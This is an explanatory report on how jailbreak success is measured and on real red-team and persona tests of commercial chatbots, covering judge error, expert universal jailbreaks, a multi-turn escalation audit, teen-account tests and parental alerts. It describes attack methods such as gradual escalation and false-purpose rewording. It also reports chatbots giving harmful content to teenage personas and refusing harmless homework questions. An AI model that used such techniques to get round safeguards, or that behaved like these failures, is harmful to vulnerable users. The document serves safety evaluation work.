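Even with an agreed definition, an automated judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues express their effect as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. In the example with 25 usable answers out of 100, suppose the judge recognises 20 of the 25 and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 75. It reports a success rate of 40%, and half of those successes are false.

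Researchers can correct for this if people label a sample of the answers. Multiplying 40% by the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right, here 50%) gives 20%. That is too low because the judge also missed five real successes. Dividing by its recall (another name for TPR, here 80%) gives the true rate of 25%.

Measured errors are often larger than in this example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) found that a dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models used as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If those figures carried over to the example, the classifier would report a success rate of about 29% instead of 25%, while the language model with the lowest recall would report less than 2%. Automated judging can therefore understate the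 success of attacks as well as overstate it. Adding harmless-looking text around a harmful answer also reversed the language models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four specialised automated judges with human labels on answers from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. To save money, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise, so the judges would be right more often in an ordinary experiment.

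The audit makes a stronger case that repeated tries can inflate measured success rates. A method that generates thousands of answers gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake, and one mistaken verdict can count as a success. In one comparison, such a method had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

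Errors can also reverse a comparison between models. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 7B and half from Llama 3 8B, all produced with one automated search method. A human reader found harmful content in 4.2% of the Llama 2 answers and 5.0% of the Llama 3 answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. A paper that used only one of these judges could have named the wrong model as the weaker one. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, most of which were clearly failed attacks. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers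 that the human reader considered harmful. Only one person labeled the answers, so the labels serve as a reference point but are not definitive.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, tests models with and without jailbreaks, scores both tests by the same rules, and reports the difference. None of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. Subtracting one score from the other removes errors that affect both tests equally, but not errors that become more common when a jailbreak distorts the answer.

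In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI began measuring the attacker's cost instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost reflects the number of tries, which a success rate can hide, and shows directly whether a filter makes attacks expensive.

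### From a laboratory score to actual use

One confirmed harmful answer proves that a weakness exists, and a developer can act on it without knowing any rate. A claim about how often users get past a filter needs much more evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial, whose results are meant to apply to patients outside the study. To apply a success rate to ChatGPT's users, researchers would need to know which harmful requests people send, how they word them, and how many times they try before giving up. A language model wrote AdvBench's requests, so they are not a sample of what users ask. An automated attacker also keeps trying for as long as its budget allows, whereas a person may stop after one refusal or reword the question for hours.

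In the experiment that most resembles ordinary behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero under every judge. With 100 answers per request, it rose to 50% under the judge that applied StrongREJECT's criteria, and to 100% under the search for refusal phrases, which also counted nonsense as success. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse. But few people would send the same message 100 times, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result can't be used to estimate the success rate for users of a current chatbot.

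A success rate also does not measure whether harm follows, which would require the user to want to act on the answer, be able to do so, and gain something from it that was not easily available elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the models' answers would not be dangerous. A high score on their benchmark therefore shows that the filters failed, but not that the user learned anything they could not have found with a search engine.

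Even the definition of success may be wrong for a person in crisis. StrongREJECT's six categories do not include self-harm, and its scoring rewards specific and convincing information. A chatbot that agreed with someone's despair without giving any information could do serious harm and still score close to zero. Wu and colleagues' method examines one answer at a time, so it would miss a danger that built up over a long conversation.

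## Expert tests of complete products, and what testers may lawfully test

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers sent requests to a bare model or to one with filters they had added. A finished product has its company's own classifiers, monitoring and account checks, and outsiders rarely know which are active. Testers have to attack the whole product and see what gets through. The results depend heavily on the attacker's skill and how long the attack lasts.

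### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of research on more than 30 advanced AI systems. The Institute is a government body that often works with the companies whose systems it tests. By publication, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

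Since every system failed, the Institute compares them by how long an expert needs to break them. Its main comparison is between two unnamed systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The tester broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98% of requests. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak, which worked on 89%.

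That is progress, but the figure comes from one attack on each of two systems. It also partly reflects what was already public, because the earlier system would have taken longer to break if nobody had published the first weakness. Seven hours is still only a working day for an expert, although the Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The gain was also largely confined to biology. For one model, the Institute needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an Institute researcher says that, as a result, a model looks robust in the company's safety document, but people post its toxic answers online soon after its release. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. So the 40-fold rise is weak evidence about filters for self-harm or harassment, which matter more to most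 users.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Using attacks from a public competition, the AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a general science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort and money that companies spend on them. It expects even good safeguards to delay misuse and give others time to prepare, but not to prevent misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and someone will eventually release one with weaker protection.

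### Results from 2026

Experts have kept finding universal jailbreaks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in spring 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent reports that the Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

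OpenAI also runs automated attacks on its own products. For the GPT-5.6 preview in mid-2026, it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor, searching for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, although Souly and colleagues had found in 2024 that jailbreaks often made answers worse. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0%, and after further fixes it was 0%, though that result applies only to this jailbreak.

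According to the same document, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 81.6% of cyber cases on deliberately difficult examples. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

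Tests by an outside group allow a comparison between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, built automatically from known jailbreak techniques, against four models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58 for one that was universal in every domain and $24 for one that was universal in cyber attacks alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

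FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with the Institute's. FAR.AI simulated a low-effort attacker, while the Institute used experts who adapted to the defences. OpenAI had also blocked the attacks those experts reported before launch. FAR.AI found that, for some models, an expert attacker could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The two strongest models therefore seem well protected against someone who copies techniques from public forums, but not against a skilled team.

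### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one kind of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that screen both prompts and answers. The company trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the service in the earlier illustration, with 100 million conversations a day, the higher refusal rate would mean about 380,000 extra refusals a day.

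Anthropic had also offered bounties for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype. Steel and colleagues report that 405 red-teamers spent 4,720 hours on the effort, with $95,000 in bounties, whereas Anthropic's announcement lists 183 active participants and more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so this result does not apply to the more practical version that Anthropic developed later. The company opened that version to public attack for a week in February 2025. Four of 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

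Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the successor, which reduces computation by checking in two stages. A lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and a stronger classifier examines only suspicious exchanges, reading the prompt and answer together. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and required about 1% more computation. Red-teamers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

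### The McGill audit

The tests above mostly cover weapons and hacking. The McGill University audit of June 2026 covered harms closer to ordinary life, using six of the seven categories in Canada's Bill C-34. Steel and colleagues wrote ten harmful objectives, such as bullying messages aimed at a particular child or propaganda against a religious minority. They tried each objective three times in English and three times in French on each of seven systems, making 420 attacks.

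An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, conducted every attack. It began with a harmless question on a related subject and moved toward the objective over as many as 20 messages. A larger Qwen model scored every answer by the StrongREJECT criteria, rating how convincing and specific it was from 1 to 5 and converting the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. An attack counted as successful if any answer scored at least 0.75. The researchers describe this as at least 4 on both scales, though ratings of 5 and 3 also meet the threshold. Human editors reviewed transcripts and found few errors, but the audit reports no error rate for the judge. By this measure, 145 attacks (35%) succeeded.

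The counts below follow from the audit's percentages.

| System | Model | Successes out of 60 | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude API | Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 2% | 0.3–9% |
| Meta AI app | Not identified | 3 | 5% | 2–14% |
| Claude app | Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 7% | 3–16% |
| ChatGPT app | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 23 | 38% | 27–51% |
| ChatGPT API | GPT-5.3-chat | 37 | 62% | 49–73% |
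| Gemini API | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 62% | 49–73% |
| Gemini app | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) | 40 | 67% | 54–77% |

The last column shows how far chance alone could have moved each rate. For a rate p based on n independent runs, the usual approximation is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.62 and n = 60, the margin is about 12 percentage points either way. The approximation fails near zero, giving Claude's API a lower limit below 0%, so the table uses the Wilson interval, a related method whose limits never fall below 0%. The intervals for Claude and Meta AI lie well below those for Gemini. But the audit's results do not establish how Claude ranks against Meta AI, or how Gemini's app ranks against its API.

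Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the 60 runs on each system were not independent. They consisted of 20 sets of three attempts at the same objective in the same language. If all three attempts in a set always gave the same result, the effective sample would be 20, and the margin for ChatGPT's API would grow from 12 points to about 21. But 27% of the sets contained both a success and a failure, so the true margin probably lies between those figures. The share of mixed sets was 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude's API.

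### Why the ChatGPT gap has no clear cause

ChatGPT's API failed in 62% of runs and its app in 38%. The 23-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 17 points if the runs are independent. The app's extra filters may not explain the difference, because the app also mostly ran a smaller model than the API, as noted earlier. A smaller model might refuse more often or give vaguer answers that score below 0.75.

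The researchers recorded no visible block by the app in the 60 conversations, but the app may still have filtered answers, because a hidden system prompt can change them without stopping the chat. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, a broker whose route may differ from OpenAI's own. To separate these causes, testers would have to run the same model through both routes and then change one filter at a time, which only OpenAI can readily do.

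Meta AI's low rate also needs careful interpretation, because its classifier stopped 52 of 60 conversations (87%), usually at the harmless opening question. It sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Since a block ended the run, most attacks never reached the harmful request. Three of the eight unblocked runs succeeded. The filter did prevent harmful answers, but partly by blocking discussion of the subject, and the audit did not measure over-refusal.

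### Differences between harms and between versions

Success rates differed widely between categories. All four successful attacks on Claude's app, and two of the three on Meta AI's, involved help with making sexual images of a real person without consent. All six such attacks on ChatGPT succeeded through the app, as did all six through the API. The researchers asked only for text, such as pointers to tools, and consider this content less directly usable than some of the self-harm material they obtained from other systems.

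Across all the systems, chatbots offered a crisis line or similar resource in 49 of 84 self-harm conversations, usually by the second reply. Claude's app offered one in 11 of 12 conversations, while Gemini's app failed to in seven of 12. In three of the 49 conversations, the chatbot went on to give the harmful content. A regulator that checked only whether a chatbot offered such a resource would pass all three.

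Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so the researchers repeated the API test on both versions. The overall success rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The samples are small, but the changes suggest that a company can lose protection in one area while improving it in another. A single release can therefore make a test result out of date. Repeating the tests need not be expensive, since the whole audit cost about $42 in API charges and used one university GPU.

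### Are the differences a design choice?

Because some systems resisted nearly every attack, Steel and colleagues conclude that the weakness of the others is "a fixable design choice" and that the technology itself is not what holds them back. Part of this conclusion is well supported. Claude's API resisted 59 of 60 attacks, so current technology can produce a chatbot that withstands this kind of attack on these ten objectives. The AI Security Institute also links strong safeguards to company effort, and FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence.

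But the audit didn't measure how many harmless requests Claude refused, and a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 0%. The audit also used only one type of attack, so it can't establish that Claude resists attacks in general. Anthropic may have trained its model well against gradual escalation in particular, and a different method might rank the companies differently.

The researchers also cite Anthropic's classifiers as evidence that strong protection is achievable but expensive. However, the audit recorded no classifier blocks in the 60 conversations with Claude's app, and the researchers attribute Claude's result to the model's own refusals. Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which were not among the ten objectives. The bounty programme therefore reveals little about what it would cost Google or OpenAI to match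 Claude's result.

"Choice" also implies that companies knew what they were giving up. Google is unlikely to have decided that its new model should help with cyberbullying more often. The change seems more likely to be a side effect of training that nobody tested for, though failing to test is also a decision. The evidence supports the narrower claim that companies could do much better on these harms than Gemini and ChatGPT did in mid-2026. The audit did not measure how much money this would take or how much less useful the chatbots would become.

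### The June 2026 report on ChatGPT images

The McGill tests did not cover image generation. That same month, news outlets reported that ChatGPT would produce violent and sexually explicit pictures. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) carries text from Business AM, which attributes the story to the BBC. The BBC's source was Mindgard, a UK company that sells AI security testing. The news stories therefore all report a single finding, by a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

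Mindgard's researchers slightly altered a widely shared prompt, originally a joke, and obtained gory scenes, images of sexual violence, and nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had added measures to block such requests, but the researchers said small changes to the wording still worked. TechCentral.ie's article doesn't give the number of attempts, so it shows that the weakness existed but not how often it appeared.

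Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, was most alarmed that ChatGPT produced explicit material without being specifically told to. If that is right, some users could get such images by copying the joke, without trying to evade a filter. The researchers' altered prompt was a jailbreak, but for those users the same images would mean that the safeguards had failed in ordinary use.

### What testers may lawfully do

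Steel and colleagues left out the seventh category in the Canadian bill, child sexual abuse material, on legal and ethical grounds. A successful test would create the material, so the tester could commit the offence the filter is meant to prevent. Limiting the test to text would not remove the risk in Canada, because the Criminal Code's definition includes some written material. The Code has a defence for acts with a legitimate scientific purpose that pose no undue risk of harm to children, but a researcher would have to rely on a court to accept it. Independent researchers therefore have the least evidence about one of the gravest harms.

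In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would protect only authorised testers, so a university team without authorisation would remain at legal risk.

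For other kinds of content, the main obstacle is usually the company's terms of service. OpenAI's ban on circumventing its safeguards applies to outside testers too, and some researchers have tested only open-weight models to avoid the risk of suspension. The terms can also weaken a study's design. Chatbots may remember earlier conversations, so the cleanest test would use a new account for every run. Steel and colleagues judged that creating thousands of accounts would be impractical and might break the platforms' rules. They found no sign in the transcripts that memory had affected their results, though it could have done so without showing there.

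Breaking a company's terms of service is not automatically a crime. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But a chatbot's harmful answer may not count as a security flaw, so the policy may not cover people who test for one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account.

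*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to close this gap. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They would also protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, since testing the product requires an account. To distinguish researchers from malicious users who claim to be researchers, independent bodies such as universities would vet applicants, or suspended researchers could appeal. Researchers also sought an exemption from US copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the platforms' control of accounts, which an exemption would not change.

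Testers who find a jailbreak must decide whom to tell. In computer security, testers usually inform the company privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. The practice fits jailbreaks imperfectly because a software repair often removes the flaw, while blocking one jailbreak can leave close variants working, as Mindgard reported. The same technique may also work on competitors' chatbots, so telling only one company could leave the others exposed.

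Publishing the full method would let other researchers check the result, but it would also let anyone copy the attack. FAR.AI published examples but withheld some attacks, and OpenAI's public safety documents leave out information that could help attackers. Private disclosure achieves much less for open-weight models, because the developer can strengthen its next release but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

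## Tests with accounts posing as teenagers or people in crisis

Campaign groups and academics test chatbots by opening accounts under invented identities, typing what a troubled teenager might type, and scoring the replies. They want to find out what answers a user such as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder would get when asking ChatGPT about food. Such a user may not be trying to break the filter, whereas expert red-teaming measures how well a filter withstands someone who is.

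### How the tests work

Testers invent a persona with an age, a history and a problem. They register an account under that age and, in some tests, link it to a second account posing as a parent's. They then work through a list of prepared prompts, often adding their own messages as the conversation develops. People, or sometimes an automated judge, then score the replies. Some tests count harmful content, as laboratory experiments do. Others count omissions, such as failing to mention a crisis hotline, or record whether the parent's inbox receives an alert.

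These tests can produce both default failures and jailbreaks. A tester who claims an innocent purpose after the chatbot refuses has used a jailbreak, though it takes no skill and any teenager might try it. The two problems need different fixes, so a developer can learn little about what to fix from a single failure rate that combines them.

### ChatGPT in mid-2025

*Fake Friend* (2025), an early test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used three ChatGPT accounts registered as 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was interested in alcohol and drugs. Researchers sent 20 prepared prompts from each account, in conversations of up to two hours with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Two accounts received a harmful answer within two minutes and the third within 20. In total, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer.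 When ChatGPT refused, researchers could often change its response by giving a simple false purpose, so the 45 may include jailbreaks as well as harmful answers given without one.

The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse, and 44% for suicide and self-harm. The 53% is the test's headline figure, but it is not a failure rate for ChatGPT's teenage accounts, because the API requests did not come from an account with a registered age. It almost entirely measures default failures, since only one of the 60 prompts stated a false purpose.

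The 1,200 answers are also weaker evidence than 1,200 independent answers would be, because the researchers used each of the 60 prompts 20 times, and repeating a prompt mostly repeated the result. All 638 harmful answers came from 36 prompts, and 89% of the 720 answers to those prompts were harmful. The other 24 prompts produced no harmful answers. The 53% therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose. Treating the 60 prompts as the sample gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,200 independent answers. Even the 13-point margin assumes that the prompts were a random sample of teenagers' questions, but the researchers drew on self-harm forums and earlier studies of online harm.

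The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it, according to Euronews (2025). This finding supports the Center's account of its own transcripts. OpenAI responded that it was still refining how the chatbot handles sensitive situations, Global News reported.

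The Center later repeated the test with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Commission programme, 53% of GPT-5's answers were harmful, up from 43% for the earlier model. But the Center's original report gave 53% for the earlier model. The two figures for that model presumably come from different sets of answers, and until someone reconciles them, they are poor evidence that GPT-5 was worse.

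A test the Center ran with CNN in November and December 2025 is more useful for comparing companies. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the persona in 76%. The prompts included signs of an extremist motive, which gave the chatbots more reason to refuse than a question about weapons alone would have.

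### Long conversations and Grok's Kids Mode

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta AI running Llama 4. The nonprofit published the assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, in November 2025. The testers used teenage accounts for every chatbot except Claude, which Anthropic offers only to adults. Their scenarios covered 13 mental-health conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, and psychosis.

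All four chatbots generally did well when a persona stated a suicidal thought outright in a short exchange, naming crisis services and encouraging the persona to talk to an adult. They did much worse in long conversations where symptoms emerged gradually. Gemini responded enthusiastically to a persona who claimed to receive messages about the future, a possible sign of psychosis. Meta AI suggested that another persona might have an eating disorder, then dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was best at connecting scattered signs and kept raising the issue when the tester played them down, but it treated one likely eating disorder as a digestive problem.

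None of these conversations required a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Meta AI did stop expressing concern when the tester blamed an upset stomach, but teenagers with eating disorders often deny having one, so the denial is not really an attack on a filter. The published evidence is mostly excerpts the group selected, so it shows what kinds of failure occur but not how often. The pattern is still believable because some filters score each message separately.

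Common Sense Media's assessment of Grok, *Grok and @grok on X*, found more basic problems. It covers the app, the website, and the account through which Grok posts publicly on X, all tested with personas aged 13 to 17. The website did not ask for an age. The app accepted whatever birthdate the user entered, and Grok took no account of later signs that the user was a child.

Grok was also unsafe for teenagers who used it honestly. With Kids Mode on, it still generated sexualised images and used sexually violent language. In long conversations, the companion character meant for teenagers drifted into explicit sexual content. Announcing the findings on 27 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) called Grok "among the worst we've seen". xAI had blamed Grok's sexualised images of real people partly on "adversarial hacking", in effect calling them jailbreaks. But on 15 January, after xAI had added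 restrictions, the testers found that such images were still relatively easy to obtain with a free account.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after its launch

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that it applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The product is not a separate model. Common Sense Media's research arm tested ChatGPT's teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August and ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them run after the launch. It rates the product an "unacceptable risk" and urges OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe.

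The filters on harmful content mostly worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It generally did not give methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating, and clinicians judged much of its advice in crises to be sound. A year earlier, GPT-4o had given harmful answers to two-thirds of the Center's eating-disorder prompts. The two tests used different prompts and scoring rules, so they cannot measure the improvement, but the difference is large enough to suggest that ChatGPT improved.

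Some of ChatGPT's boundaries were weaker than they appeared. It sometimes said it would not act out a violent scene and then continued it. It declined when a tester proposed a romance, but could answer as the tester's partner when a question assumed a relationship. OpenAI's rules also prohibit the model from suggesting that it has feelings for a young user. The Institute ran 168 prompts on this and related subjects and found that most answers had barely changed since before the launch.

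The most serious findings are that many replies left out crisis hotlines and referrals to professionals. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, 33% of replies to these prompts named a crisis hotline before the launch, and 23% did after it. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, while the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

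The change in hotline referrals varied greatly by topic.

| Topic of prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

To judge whether chance could explain such changes, treat the two rounds as independent samples of n = 201 replies each. The margin of error for the difference between rates p₁ and p₂ is then

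1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The margin of error for hotlines is about 9 percentage points, slightly less than the 10-point fall. The 7-point rise for trusted adults also exceeds its margin of about 6 points. Because the prompts were the same in both rounds, comparing the replies prompt by prompt would be a more precise test.

The Institute emphasises in its summary that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The Institute found that 74% of replies after the launch named at least one resource, meaning a hotline, a professional or a general medical service, compared with 77% before it. Most of the shortfall therefore existed before the launch, and the 3-point fall is well within the margin of error. A trusted adult doesn't count as a resource under this rule, so a reply that told a child in distress to find a parent could still count as a miss. That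 seems fair for a teenager describing suicidal plans, but less so for one describing a low mood.

Naming a hotline every time would not solve the problem, because a teenager who sees the same notice repeatedly may stop reading it. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of the prompts needed one. The hotlines ChatGPT named were current, but in a separate test of Google's AI search, Common Sense Media found that some answers recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

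The replies also became about half as long and harder to read. On the same prompts, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 serious prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% contained one. Shorter replies leave less room for questions and phone numbers, which may explain part of the decline in both.

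### OpenAI's reply and the limits of the comparison

OpenAI rejected the findings, saying the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The company said its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the same period. It gave no figures, and an increase in the total could simply mean that more teenagers were using ChatGPT.

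Both sides could still be right, because the overall rate depends on the mix of topics. Suppose teenagers raised only two of the topics in the table, depression and substance use. If 80% of the conversations were about depression, the share of replies naming a hotline would fall from 51% to 14%. If 80% were about substance use, the share would rise from 16% to 47%. The Institute spread its prompts across conditions to test each one, so their mix may not resemble what OpenAI receives. Rates for each topic from OpenAI's records would settle the question.

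The Institute acknowledges several limits. It tested the two versions one after the other, so it cannot separate the effect of the teenage settings from that of any change in the underlying model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and a newer model may have written some of the later replies. Testing both versions in the same weeks would be better, though only OpenAI could arrange that. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice or image generation. ChatGPT never asked for proof of age, so the results describe accounts that OpenAI believed to be teenage or adult based on the birthdates the testers entered.

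The Institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of replies on which two scorers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each scorer passes 75% of the replies, they will agree on 62.5% by chance alone, so an agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.47. This matters little for the hotline figures, since two people reading the same reply will rarely disagree about whether it names a hotline. It matters more for judgements about whether a reply was good or sounded too much like a friend. The Center's 2025 test had a similar weakness. A second researcher checked the first one's labels, which is less demanding than scoring the answers independently.

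ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Nothing in the harsh rating suggests that the funding softened it. The Institute showed OpenAI a draft before publication and corrected some facts, but says OpenAI had no control over the findings.

### Alerts to parents

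OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can change some settings but cannot read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* promises safety notifications only "in limited situations". In July 2026 the company expanded these notifications to cover, among other things, a ban on a teenager's account for violent activity. An update that month to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the alerts are deliberately narrow and should not respond to fiction, gaming or general anger.

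*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test from the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers had a language model write prompts in a child's voice and refined them through the API. People then entered the prompts into ChatGPT from a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox for alerts. Prompts about physical harm, pornography and some health questions sometimes triggered alerts, but those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware never did.

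OpenAI had not promised to alert parents about fraud or malware, which partly explains the missing alerts. The researchers' main point is that parents would be wrong to expect a warning about every serious problem. They also found that ChatGPT gave fewer unsuitable answers than GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had, but that it refused many harmless questions, such as those about anatomy homework, without notifying parents.

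To find out what triggers an alert to parents, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Four personas, aged 13 to 17, disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating within the first few messages and continued for five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert.

Longer testing produced four alerts. Before the launch, an account that the testers had used for weeks produced two, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another heavily used account produced two more, each within an hour of the testers raising the subject. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a disclosure is.

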